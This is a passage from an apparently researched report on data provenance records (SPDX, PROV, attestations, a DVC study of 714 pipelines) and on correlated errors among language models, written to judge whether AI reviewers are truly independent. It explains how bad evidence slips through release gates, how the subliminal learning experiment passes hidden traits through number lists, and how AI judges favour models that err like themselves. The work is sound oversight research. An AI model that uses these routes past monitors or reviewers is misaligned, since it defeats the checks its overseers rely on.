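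The colleague who presented *What's new in SPDX 3.1* on Bennet's behalf said the group would probably look at facts people now have to put in comments and try to include them before the release. Labeling guidelines would be a good candidate. The slides also show a tool that gathers a model's metadata from several places, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and flags conflicts between them. It could catch a wrong entry in one source, but not an ancestor missing from all of them.

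The official international standard is further behind. The current edition, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, describes SPDX 2.2.1, which predates the dataset and AI profiles. National standards bodies began voting on a revision based on SPDX 3.0 on March 16, 2026, according to ISS, Serbia's standards institute. The vote had closed by June, but ISO still listed the revision as under development. A contract that requires only compliance with the 2021 edition therefore doesn't give an assessor any "trainedOn" links.

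### CycloneDX, DataBOM and TAIBOM

CycloneDX, from the security organization OWASP, is SPDX's main competitor. It also lets creators declare whether a list is complete. *TAIBOM*, by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, describes CycloneDX as weak on ancestry because it can list datasets and their hashes but not how one dataset relates to another. The paper promotes its own format. It also says that SPDX has no specific schema for datasets and no way to distinguish training sets from test sets, but SPDX 3.0 has both, so the paper's account of CycloneDX may be out of date too.

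Safronov and colleagues' own proposal, the Trusted AI Bill of Materials (TAIBOM), emphasizes trust more. Each training dataset gets a signed hash, and signed links connect it to the training code and the finished model. They point out that comparing hashes can reveal when somebody has reused a dataset. If two channels learned from identical files, this would quickly identify the shared data. It wouldn't have connected the repackaged COVID-19 collections, though, because their makers had selected and combined images. Hashing every image separately would at least catch unaltered copies.

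Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain-Enabled Accountability in Data Supply Chain*, propose DataBOM, which focuses on the ancestry of datasets. Each dataset's record includes its version, the datasets it came from, what somebody did to it, and who was responsible. The records are stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter afterwards. If somebody merges several datasets and gives the result a new identifier, it counts as a new dataset, so its ancestry can be traced only if the new record names the old datasets.

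DataBOM's minimum metadata doesn't include a completeness statement. A trail can also start too late. In the case study, a research institute buys a dataset from an outside organization, and the institute's data scientist creates the first record after the data arrives. Anything that happened before the purchase is missing unless the seller also kept records.

### Records that software makes while the pipeline runs

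Software can instead log what each program reads and writes. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a family of standards called PROV for exchanging such records. PROV describes entities, which are things such as datasets or models; activities, which happen over time, such as training; and agents, which are people, organizations or programs that bear some responsibility for an activity. If a training run used a dataset and produced a model, PROV links the run to the dataset with "used" and links the model to the run with "wasGeneratedBy".

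PROV suits labeling better than SPDX does because it can record labeling as an activity and the labeling company as its agent. It can also record the plan that the agent followed, such as a specific version of the labeling guideline. A search for common ancestors could then follow links to companies and guidelines as easily as links to datasets.

In *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) present a library that writes PROV records during training. It logs input and output files, settings, and measurements such as energy use. They consider provenance underused in machine learning. Recording it takes work and can slow a system down, and developers often don't see an immediate benefit. Padovani and colleagues also note that developers often prepare a dataset through a long series of improvised steps whose details tend to get lost.

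OpenLineage is a standard for similar records of data-processing jobs. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, recommend it because its records list the inputs a job actually read, so developers don't have to list them by hand.

But logging only captures what happens inside the pipeline. If a contractor delivers labeled images as a single compressed file, the log will include the file and every program that read it. It won't include the annotators, their guideline, or the detector that suggested the first bounding boxes, so somebody has to declare these.

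### What a signature proves

Anyone can label a bill of materials "complete", so it helps to know who did. An attestation is a signed statement that a named party carried out a named step on named inputs. The in-toto system chains these statements so that the output of one step becomes the input of the next.

For example, a labeling company could sign a statement that it made a set of labels from a set of images, following version 3 of a guideline. The statement would include the hash of each file. If the signature is valid, somebody with the company's signing key made this statement about exactly these files, and nobody has altered it since. The assessor still doesn't know whether the annotators followed version 3 or whether another company corrected the labels before the statement was signed.

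SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far people can trust the records of a software build. Even its higher grades don't guarantee that the list of inputs is complete, because version 1.0 treats completeness as best effort. A developer can support a claim of completeness by training the model on a computer with no network connection and only the listed files. This is good evidence that nothing else went into that training run, but it doesn't show where the listed files came from.

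To test how much signatures help, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release gate, a program that checks the evidence for a new version of an AI system and approves or blocks its release. They tried nine ways of getting bad evidence through, such as editing a test result after it was signed, presenting results from a different deployment, and having the development team certify its own work. A gate that checked little more than whether signatures were valid stopped three. The full gate, which also checked whether the signer was allowed to sign and whether the evidence matched the current files, stopped eight.

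In the remaining case, a fairness test depended on a definition of the groups to compare, but nobody had included that definition in the test's list of inputs. When the definition changed, all the signatures were still valid and all the listed files still matched, so every gate let the old result through.

### A replay of 714 pipelines

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla then measured how often developers leave out inputs in practice. They studied projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that tracks data and models alongside code. The developer divides the pipeline into stages, such as cleaning the data, training the model and evaluating it. For each stage, a file lists the command to run, the inputs, the settings and the outputs. When somebody reruns the pipeline, DVC skips every stage whose listed inputs and settings are unchanged and reuses the old result. This saves a lot of computing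 time, but if the list is incomplete, DVC may reuse a result that is no longer correct.

On October 13, 2026, they collected 3,524 candidate projects from public code searches. They dropped duplicates and projects with fewer than two stages, fewer than ten usable commits (saved changes), or no Python code they could analyze. This left 714 pipelines with 38,083 commits. A typical pipeline had four stages and 23 commits.

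They replayed each project's history in three steps:

1. For every commit, they worked out which stages DVC would have rerun according to the declared inputs.
2. A program worked out what each stage really depended on. It read the stage's code, followed every import of other code in the project, and noted any configuration files that the code named. It ignored changes to comments and formatting.
3. If one of a stage's real inputs had changed but DVC would have reused the old result, they counted this as stale reuse.

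Incomplete lists were common. In the latest versions of the projects, 54% of the 3,969 Python stages used at least one undeclared code file from the same project, and 66% of the pipelines had such a stage. About 6% of stages didn't declare their own main script.

Most of these gaps were usually harmless, because an undeclared file rarely changed without a declared one changing too. DVC's rule would have reused 83.4% of stage results, and in 3.3% of commits at least one reused result was stale. All the stale results occurred in 218 pipelines (31%). Counting changes to the software environment, such as a new library version, raises the share of commits with a stale result to 13.2%.

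Mukhopadhyay and Nalla checked 40 of the flagged commits by hand and found that the undeclared input was real in 36. In 14, the change had plausibly affected the result, which suggests that about 1.2% of all commits reused a result that was materially out of date. In one project, somebody had rewritten the instructions for an AI agent under test, but the old test results would have remained in place.

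They also tried rerunning 40 flagged stages, but only three gave a usable comparison, and one of those produced a different result. Many of the others failed because a file or software package was missing, which is often a sign that the list was incomplete.

Incomplete lists also occur in serious projects. The assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois, uses DVC for the model that produces initial property values for homes. Until August 2024, its DVC file didn't list the scripts that the stages ran. When one line was corrected in January 2024 in the script for the evaluation stage, which calculates how fair the valuations are, DVC would have treated that stage as unchanged and kept the old statistics. In the replay, stale reuse occurred in 83 of the 264 commits before the office added the scripts to the list, and in none of the 141 afterwards.

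Across the whole collection, 4.9% of the evaluation results that DVC would have reused were stale, the highest rate of any stage, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared DVC's rule with four others. One is a fail-closed rule, under which every stage has to run again if a code, configuration or environment file changes and no stage has declared that file.

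| Rule for what to rerun | Stages rerun | Commits with stale reuse | Commits with stale reuse, counting the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, every time | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Declared inputs only (DVC) | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Declared inputs and imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Declared inputs, imported code and environment | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Fail-closed | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

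The fail-closed rule removed most of the stale reuse but required rerunning more than half of all stages. Finding the imported code automatically worked about as well for code and configuration, and it added very little overhead. The fail-closed rule can also miss a change to a file that one stage declares and another uses without declaring. The change doesn't count as unexplained, so the second stage may not run again.

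The true rate of stale reuse in these projects is probably higher, because the analysis couldn't detect files from outside the project or files whose names the code builds as it runs. Many public DVC projects are coursework or personal experiments, and companies may keep better or worse lists.

### When a search finds no common ancestor

The replay was about missing code and configuration files, so its percentages don't apply directly to missing datasets, annotators or guidelines. But people probably overlook both kinds of gap for the same reason. A pipeline with an incomplete list usually runs well, and so does a detector whose record lacks a parent dataset. Missing code can also hide an ancestor directly, since one line in an undeclared configuration file can make a program download a pretrained network.

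The fail-closed rule's blind spot also has a close parallel. Suppose channel A's record includes a public dataset that channel B's developers also used but did not record. The dataset looks fully documented, but the search finds no connection to B.

A single missing link can hide a common ancestor. Suppose two channels have one common ancestor, three links upstream of each. A search finds it only if all six links are recorded. If each link has a 90% chance of being recorded, independently of the others, the search has about a 53% chance of finding the ancestor. An assessor who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the channels had such an ancestor should still put the probability at about 32% after a search that finds nothing. If each link has a 99% chance of being recorded, that probability falls below 6%.

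A search can account for incomplete records with its own fail-closed rule. The software reports an open end at any item that lacks a statement that its list of inputs is complete. It reports "no common ancestor" only if it finds no matches and no open ends. A single open end in either channel blocks this result, because the missing input could be anything in the other channel's history. With today's documentation, most searches would probably end with a list of open ends, which the assessor could still use to decide which questions to ask.

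Sometimes an assessor can deal with an open end without finding out what is behind it. Suppose the company behind channel A filmed all of its own training data, never let the recordings leave its servers, and can list everything made from them. If B isn't on that list, B's open ends can't lead to those recordings. A complete "ancestorOf" link in SPDX is useful here because it covers an item's descendants. The method doesn't work for public datasets, since nobody knows everyone who has used them. It would work for a labeling company only if the company named its other clients.

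Spot checks can show whether the completeness statements can be trusted. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla simulated a similar approach for pipelines, in which DVC reran a random 10% of the stages it would otherwise have skipped. They assumed that each rerun of a stale stage would expose the problem. The number of commits with stale reuse fell by 22% when the developers added only the missing inputs that the reruns exposed, and by 55% when they switched the whole pipeline to automatic tracking of imported code after the first discovery.

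An assessor could pick a few datasets from each record and ask the people who made them where the images and labels came from. If one of these datasets turns out to have an undeclared parent, the assessor should add the missing link and stop relying on the same team's other completeness statements until somebody has checked them.

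## Language models from different companies

The people who made a dataset can answer an assessor's questions only if the assessor can find them and they are free to talk. This is rarely true for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text and publish little about where it came from. People who want one model to check another's work therefore tend to judge independence by whether different companies made the models. If OpenAI's model writes some code and Anthropic's model finds nothing wrong with it, that looks like two independent opinions.

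Researchers can test this assumption without any training records. They give many models the same questions and compare the wrong answers.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards that score models on multiple-choice questions. Stanford's had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. Hugging Face's had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. This happened 60% of the time on Stanford's questions, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

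This measure ignores how often both models are wrong in the first place, so it isn't the coincident-failure ratio. But Kim and colleagues also report how often models agree overall, and how often they agree when at least one is wrong. Together, the three figures are enough for a rough estimate of the ratio for two average models from different companies (and, on Hugging Face, with different architectures):

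| | Stanford | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Each model wrong | 29% | 54% |
| Both wrong, if independent | 8% | 29% |
| Both wrong, estimated | 16% | 41% |
| Coincident-failure ratio | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Same wrong answer, if independent and random | 3% | 4% |
| Same wrong answer, estimated | 10% | 16% |

The last two rows matter most to someone who accepts an answer whenever two models agree. On either test, they would accept wrong answers roughly four times as often as expected if the models were independent. Some of this excess is unsurprising, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and even two unrelated models might choose the same one.

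Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate which features of a model pair predict more agreement on errors. Coming from the same company added 2 percentage points on Stanford's questions and 7 on Hugging Face's. Sharing an architecture added 8 on Hugging Face's, the only set for which they knew the architectures. Models of similar size also agreed slightly more. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, expected agreement rose by about 14 points on Stanford's questions and 5 on Hugging Face's. Choosing a second model from a different company helped a little, but choosing two very accurate models could easily cancel the benefit. Together, these features explained 34% of the variation in agreement between pairs on Hugging Face's questions and 61% on Stanford's.

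Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of Stanford's questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of them. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer to only 97% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the Google and Writer models. One may descend from the other, or the leaderboard may have stored the same answers under both names. If the stored answers are correct, anyone who paired these two models for independence would practically have been using one model twice.

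Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score résumés for job openings, and simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers judged independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a mixture of language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

### Similarity and capability

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that better models make more similar mistakes. They wanted a measure that doesn't simply reward accuracy, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Their measure is

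κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the same chance for two independent models with the same accuracies as these two. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

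Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both tests, similarity rose with accuracy.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge 39 models' written answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). The bias extended beyond related models. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A model that reviews another model's work is therefore more likely to approve an error it would have made itself.

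Mistakes in the tests could explain part of the link between capability and shared errors. Two perfect models would lose points only where the answer key is wrong, and they would give the same answer to each of those questions, so they would look completely dependent. As models improve, faulty questions make up a growing share of their recorded errors.

### Forecasts from three companies

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each model estimated the probability of "yes", and Spiro defined the error as this estimate minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

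The models' training text might have included some outcomes, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions on which all three models were right with extreme confidence. The average correlation barely changed. He concludes that the models act as one oracle with some noise, and notes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

However, these correlations are partly a result of how Spiro defines an error. Suppose every event has a true probability of either 20% or 80%, and two forecasters each miss it by 20 points, up or down, independently of each other. Their errors in Spiro's sense would still have a correlation of 0.8, because Spiro subtracts the same unpredictable outcome from both forecasts.

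This probably doesn't account for the whole result. The human forecasts on Metaculus had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the models. If the human forecasts captured everything knowable about these events, chance in the outcomes would give models with otherwise independent errors a correlation of only about 0.5. But people on Metaculus could follow the news, while the models saw only the question and its background, so some of the remaining correlation may come from missing the same news. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared bias.

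Spiro's models are also several generations old. If the trend that Kim and Goel found has continued, current models may be more alike, but these studies can't show whether it has.

### Programs by coding agents

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) counts two 2026 studies as repetitions of the Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents. Only the study by Ron and colleagues, described earlier, used the original specification and actual agents. Its programs came from five agent systems and 23 models and were written in Python, Rust or Pascal.

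The faulty programs were even more alike than the total number of joint failures suggests. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Ron and colleagues compared the other 21 in pairs and found 121 pairs that failed on exactly the same inputs. This is possible only if 16 of the 21 programs had identical failures and two others matched each other. Identical failures occurred in 65% of the pairs from the same agent system and 55% of the pairs from different systems, so changing systems made them only slightly less common.

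Majority voting among three programs worked well against isolated bad programs. The worst single program failed on 10,469 of the million inputs, and the worst trio failed on 419. But if a trio included two of the 16 matching programs, those two outvoted the third on every input where they failed.

The other study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), prompted twelve models directly, without agents, to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. It discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests. For a typical problem, 66% of pairs of the remaining programs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce.

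The study then measured reliability on a scale where 1 is perfect. A single program averaged 0.88. A majority vote among five programs raised this to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was only 24%. Using several models was therefore clearly better than using one. Changing the programming language mattered less, and changing the style of the prompt hardly mattered.

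Nogueira and colleagues scored each pair by how far its shared failures exceeded chance, with 0 meaning independence. The scores depended heavily on which models were paired. Programs from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80 on ordinary inputs, the lowest of any pair of models. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 2.40, about the usual score for programs from a single model. Both pairs combine models from two companies, so knowing that the companies differed would not have distinguished the two pairs.

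Unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed value, had a higher average score than ordinary ones, 3.39 against 2.04. But the score also grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many tests for unusual inputs. If the correlation were the same for both, the extra tests alone would raise 2.04 to about 3.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, while Kim and Goel found the opposite. The two studies used different tasks and measures. Multiple-choice questions limit a model to a few wrong answers, whereas a program can go wrong in many ways. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a trend from one kind of task holds for another.

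### Possible causes

Shared training data is one of several possible explanations for these results. Spiro lists overlapping text, similar training on human ratings of answers, and the transformer architecture that all three of his models use. Another possible explanation is that some questions are hard for every model.

Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend with capability. Difficulty seems to matter more for programs, since most of the failures Ron and colleagues found came from two of the specification's 15 conditions, both about fitting points inside a circle. Nogueira and colleagues' baseline treats all tests within a category as equally hard, so a few difficult tests can make any two programs look dependent.

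The evidence on architecture is mixed. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that using Mamba, an alternative architecture, may not be enough to make models more diverse. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models with the same architecture. But many of the Hugging Face models are modified versions of other models, so two with the same architecture may also have started from the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

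The trend with capability was stronger in models with extra training to follow instructions. Companies may use similar examples for this training, or hire the same contractors to write and rate answers. They may also be training for the same behavior.

The evidence for shared text is indirect. Spiro found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT's release varied across topics in much the same way as the models' biases, with a correlation of 0.87. This would make sense if the models had learned these biases from what people wrote. But the comparison covered only five topics, and the correlation was −0.28 for questions that closed after ChatGPT's release.

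Kim and colleagues' regressions do not include a variable for training data. Someone with the developers' records could add one, such as the share of text that two models have in common, and see how much of the agreement it explains. Without the records, a researcher cannot tell whether two models made the same mistake because they learned it from the same web page or because the question was hard.

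An experiment could separate the causes by training otherwise identical models on different data. Gottschalk and colleagues did this with small image classifiers, and splitting the data lowered the correlation only modestly. Repeating the experiment with large language models would be very expensive. Goel and colleagues also note that nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

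### Traits that pass through numbers

The record should also include a model's ancestry, meaning the model it started from and any models that produced its training data. A 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues on "subliminal learning" shows why. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and their own version of it:

1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as cats.
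2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

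A reader would find nothing about cats in the training data. A datasheet that described it as "lists of three-digit numbers" would be correct but would omit which model wrote the lists. If the developers of two channels fine-tuned the same base model on different lists from one teacher, both channels could acquire the teacher's bias even if their datasets shared no lists. An assessor would need to know which model wrote the data and which model each channel started from.

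Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a training method that uses less computation because it leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the text before the question. One model named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training with a standard introduction ("You are Qwen…") before the question, it named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same introduction and 13% when tested without it. They saw no effect in a different model, Llama 3.1.

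Subliminal learning is therefore a poor explanation for the similarities between models from different companies. A model much more commonly acquires a base model's errors by inheriting its weights. The experiment is still a good reason to record the training method and base model along with the data, because the same lists of numbers affected some student models strongly and others not at all.

### Ghanem's table of what two models may share

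Ghanem writes about software security, where one model may write code, another may defend it and a third may attack it to find flaws. His table has six dimensions along which two such roles can overlap:

| Dimension | What they may share | Likely result | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1: Data | Public code, web text, documentation | The same idea of what is normal; the same exposure to data that an attacker planted | Disclosure of overlap; harmless markers in public sources |
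| D2: Ancestry | Starting weights, a common teacher, architecture | Nearly identical errors; attacks that work on both | Joint failures on prepared examples |
| D3: Training and vendor | Safety-training data, test suites | A preference for their own kind of output; the same refusals | Comparisons across vendors; reviews that hide who wrote the work |
| D4: Tools and context | Agent software, instructions, search sources | The same configuration flaws | An audit of the setup |
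| D5: Method of checking | Reliance on learned models instead of conventional analysis or proof | Gaps common to learned models | Joint failures for each type of error |
| D6: Standard for the check | The model's expectation or a written specification | Errors in the specification pass every check | Review by whoever needs the system |

Choosing a different company addresses D3 and part of D2. Two companies may still train on the same public text or start from the same openly available model. The table doesn't list labelers or labeling guidelines separately, so an assessor should add them under D1 or D3.

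Ghanem argues that independence is a property of a pair of systems, so nobody can certify a single model as independent. A reviewer may be independent of one code-writing model but make the same mistakes as another. This is a problem for IEEE 1012, an engineering standard that requires a reviewer to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two organizations could meet all three conditions while licensing the same language model.

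His proposed test for a pair of models uses the coincident-failure ratio, which is the rate at which the reviewer misses the first model's flaws divided by the rate at which it misses flaws from other sources. If the reviewer misses 30% of the first model's flaws and 12% of the others, the ratio is 2.5, and multiplying the two models' separate failure rates would understate the chance that both fail by a factor of 2.5. The tester should repeat the test for each type of error and after every update to either model.

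A high ratio could also mean the flaws from other sources were easier to find. If the tester deliberately inserted them, they may be more obvious than the mistakes a model makes naturally. Using natural mistakes from several unrelated models would make the comparison fairer.

Ghanem hypothesizes that all three security roles fail together but reports no experiment of his own. He also predicts that measured overlap in data, ancestry and training will indicate joint failures better than company names do. Kim and colleagues' regressions fit the part about company names, since being from the same company made little difference. Testing the part about overlap requires measuring it, which for most commercial models depends on what their developers disclose.

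### The European Union's training summaries

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. This applies to openly available models too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. It covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning, but the required detail depends on the source:

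| Source | What the provider must disclose | Use for comparing two models |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Their names | Can show a common ancestor |
| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content, plus a general description | Shows shared sites but not shared pages |
| Commercially licensed data | Limited information | Little |
| Other private datasets | Names only if already public, otherwise a general description | Little |
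| Users' data | Minimal information | Little |
| Text from other AI models | Names of models on the market, otherwise a description | Can reveal a common teacher |
| An existing model that the provider modified | Its name | Can reveal a common base model |

Smaller companies may list fewer websites. The last two rows are the most useful to an assessor. If two companies both trained on text from a third company's model, their summaries should name that model. The summaries could also show whether two products started from the same openly available model.

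Shared websites are less informative because almost any two large models will have some big sites in common. Providers don't have to give the exact mix of sources, so the records may not show that one model learned from a few thousand pages of a site and the other from millions. The notice's description of the template doesn't mention the people who rate answers during training or the instructions they follow.

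The summaries are even less suited to showing that two models have nothing in common. The list can omit up to 90% of the websites, and two general descriptions of private data could refer to the same dataset. An assessor has to treat any overlap in these sources as unknown.

The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's AI Office could start enforcing it a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries as of January 12, 2026, none from a major provider. That was before enforcement could begin, so the number may have grown since.

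### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), developers must describe the sources of the data, when they collected it, whether they are still collecting it, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information.

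Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law. On March 5, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend it during the lawsuit because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that this was not a ruling that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) records a brief in support of transparency filed there on July 22, when the law was still in force and the appeal was undecided.

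High-level summaries, like the general descriptions in the EU's template, don't show how much training text two models share. If two developers both write "publicly available web pages, collected since 2020", their models may share almost all of their text or very little. The collection dates help somewhat. For example, if one developer stopped collecting before a faulty dataset existed, its model can't have learned from that dataset unless the summary is wrong.

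### Why developers withhold more

Developers mainly argue that their choice of data is a trade secret. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports that xAI claims companies spend a lot of time and money finding good training data, and that AB 2013 would "eviscerate" protection of this work. The company also argued that the law is too vague and takes valuable property without compensation. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge was not persuaded by what he called "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

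The concern is partly reasonable, because a competitor could learn a lot from a precise list of datasets and their proportions. The European Commission accepted this argument when it limited the detail that the EU summaries require about licensed and private data and left out the exact mix of datasets. Developers may also worry about lawsuits, since one stated purpose of the summaries is to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

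Developers with reasons not to publish their provenance records could still compare them confidentially. Two developers could give a trusted third party a hash of every document in their training data, and the third party could report what share of the hashes match. Competitors would learn very little from that number. The comparison would miss documents that either developer had edited. It would also leave out the people who rated the models' answers, so the third party would need the names of the rating contractors and copies of their instructions.

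## Finding shared origins when no record was kept

Comparing hashes and contractors' names works only if both developers still have them. When the records are missing, an assessor can look for signs of a shared origin in the datasets and trained models. Researchers have learned a lot this way about where data came from, but much less about who labeled it.

### Tracing MNIST's digits to the people who wrote them

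MNIST is a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits that researchers have used to compare classifiers since the 1990s. Its creators took the digits from a larger archive published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but no complete record of how they processed the images survives. They never released another 50,000 test images, which are now lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, rebuilt the dataset and traced each digit to its writer.

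Their main source was two paragraphs in a 1994 paper that Bottou had co-written. NIST had collected digits from Census Bureau employees and from 500 high school students, whose writing was harder to classify. According to the paper, MNIST's creators put digits from 250 of the students in the training set and digits from the other 250 in the test set, then filled the rest of each set with employees' digits. The paper is much vaguer about how they cropped, shrank and centered the images.

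Yadav and Bottou worked in rounds:

1. They wrote a program that followed the description and used an unusual resampling method they knew from old code. The results looked like MNIST, but many digits have similar shapes, so they couldn't reliably tell which image matched which.
2. They found a few matches they could be sure of. For instance, the lightest zero in their training set matched the lightest zero in MNIST's. They adjusted the program until the gray pixels along the edges came out the same.
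3. They measured the difference between their images and MNIST's, allowing for small shifts, and used a standard algorithm to pair up the two sets with the smallest total difference.
4. They inspected the worst pairs, corrected the program and started again.

At first, the recipe gave one zero too many and one eight too few. The extra zero turned out to be a duplicate that MNIST's creators had noticed and removed.

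Yadav and Bottou matched all 60,000 training images and all 10,000 official test images to NIST's originals, which come with writer numbers. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, no pixel in the reconstructed training images was off by more than 3, although 147 images were shifted by one pixel. MNIST also has more pixels with a value of exactly 128 than the reconstruction does. Yadav and Bottou couldn't think of a simple procedure that would cause this, but it doesn't cast doubt on who wrote the digits.

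The writer numbers show whether two subsets of MNIST have people in common. Suppose two teams split the training images. If one team takes the first 30,000 and the other takes the rest, both will almost certainly have digits by all 250 students. If they take alternate images, one team gets all the students' digits, and the only writers they share are roughly 20 employees near the end of the file. The teams have no images in common under either split, and MNIST's own files can't be used to tell which split leaves them with shared students.

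The reconstruction also helps measure joint failures. If two classifiers each misread 1% of digits independently, the official test set should produce only about one joint failure, which is too few to estimate a coincident-failure ratio. Adding the 50,000 recovered digits raises the expected number to six. In addition, 48 employees wrote half of the official test images, and these images are so clean that they cause few errors.

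All of this depended on NIST's archive, which still had the original images and the writer numbers. Without it, Yadav and Bottou could at best have guessed from the handwriting which digits came from the same person. They also had old code, Bottou's experience, and help from MNIST's three creators. An assessor who investigates a contractor's dataset 25 years later is unlikely to have comparable records and help.

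### A datasheet for BookCorpus, written afterwards

BookCorpus is a collection of free e-books from Smashwords, a website for self-published authors. Google used it to train BERT and OpenAI used it to train the first GPT, so the two language models share a source of training data. The researchers who collected the books described them in only a short paragraph and six statistics. Years later, Bandy and Vincent tried to complete a datasheet for BookCorpus in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021).

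BookCorpus was no longer officially available, and its web page told visitors to collect their own copy from Smashwords. But the files were still on the server, and Bandy and Vincent were able to download them because of a security flaw, which they reported. They found that the advertised 11,038 books included only 7,185 different ones: 4,255 appeared once, 2,101 twice, 741 three times, 82 four times, and 6 five times.

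The extra copies probably arose because Smashwords lists some books under several genres. If Google and OpenAI both used the files as they were, both models were trained on the same few thousand books more often than on the rest. Neither company's developers would have known this from the published description.

Bandy and Vincent counted the books but couldn't find out which of the researchers collected them, when, or whether they kept the raw data, so they answered "Unknown" to each question. They also aren't certain that their files are the version BERT's developers used. The individual books contain about 812 million words, while the combined text contains 985 million, and 98 of the book files are empty.

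Smashwords is a much worse archive than NIST's because it keeps changing. Bandy and Vincent matched 2,680 of the books to current listings, and 406 of these were no longer free. Anyone who collected the free books again would therefore get a different dataset. A replacement from 2020 has almost 18,000 books and goes by at least five names, including BookCorpusOpen, BookCorpus2 and Books1.

Two collections from Smashwords could also share many authors even if they shared no books. Among the site's free books in 2021, the most productive 10% of authors had written 59% of the words.

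### Searching two datasets for copies

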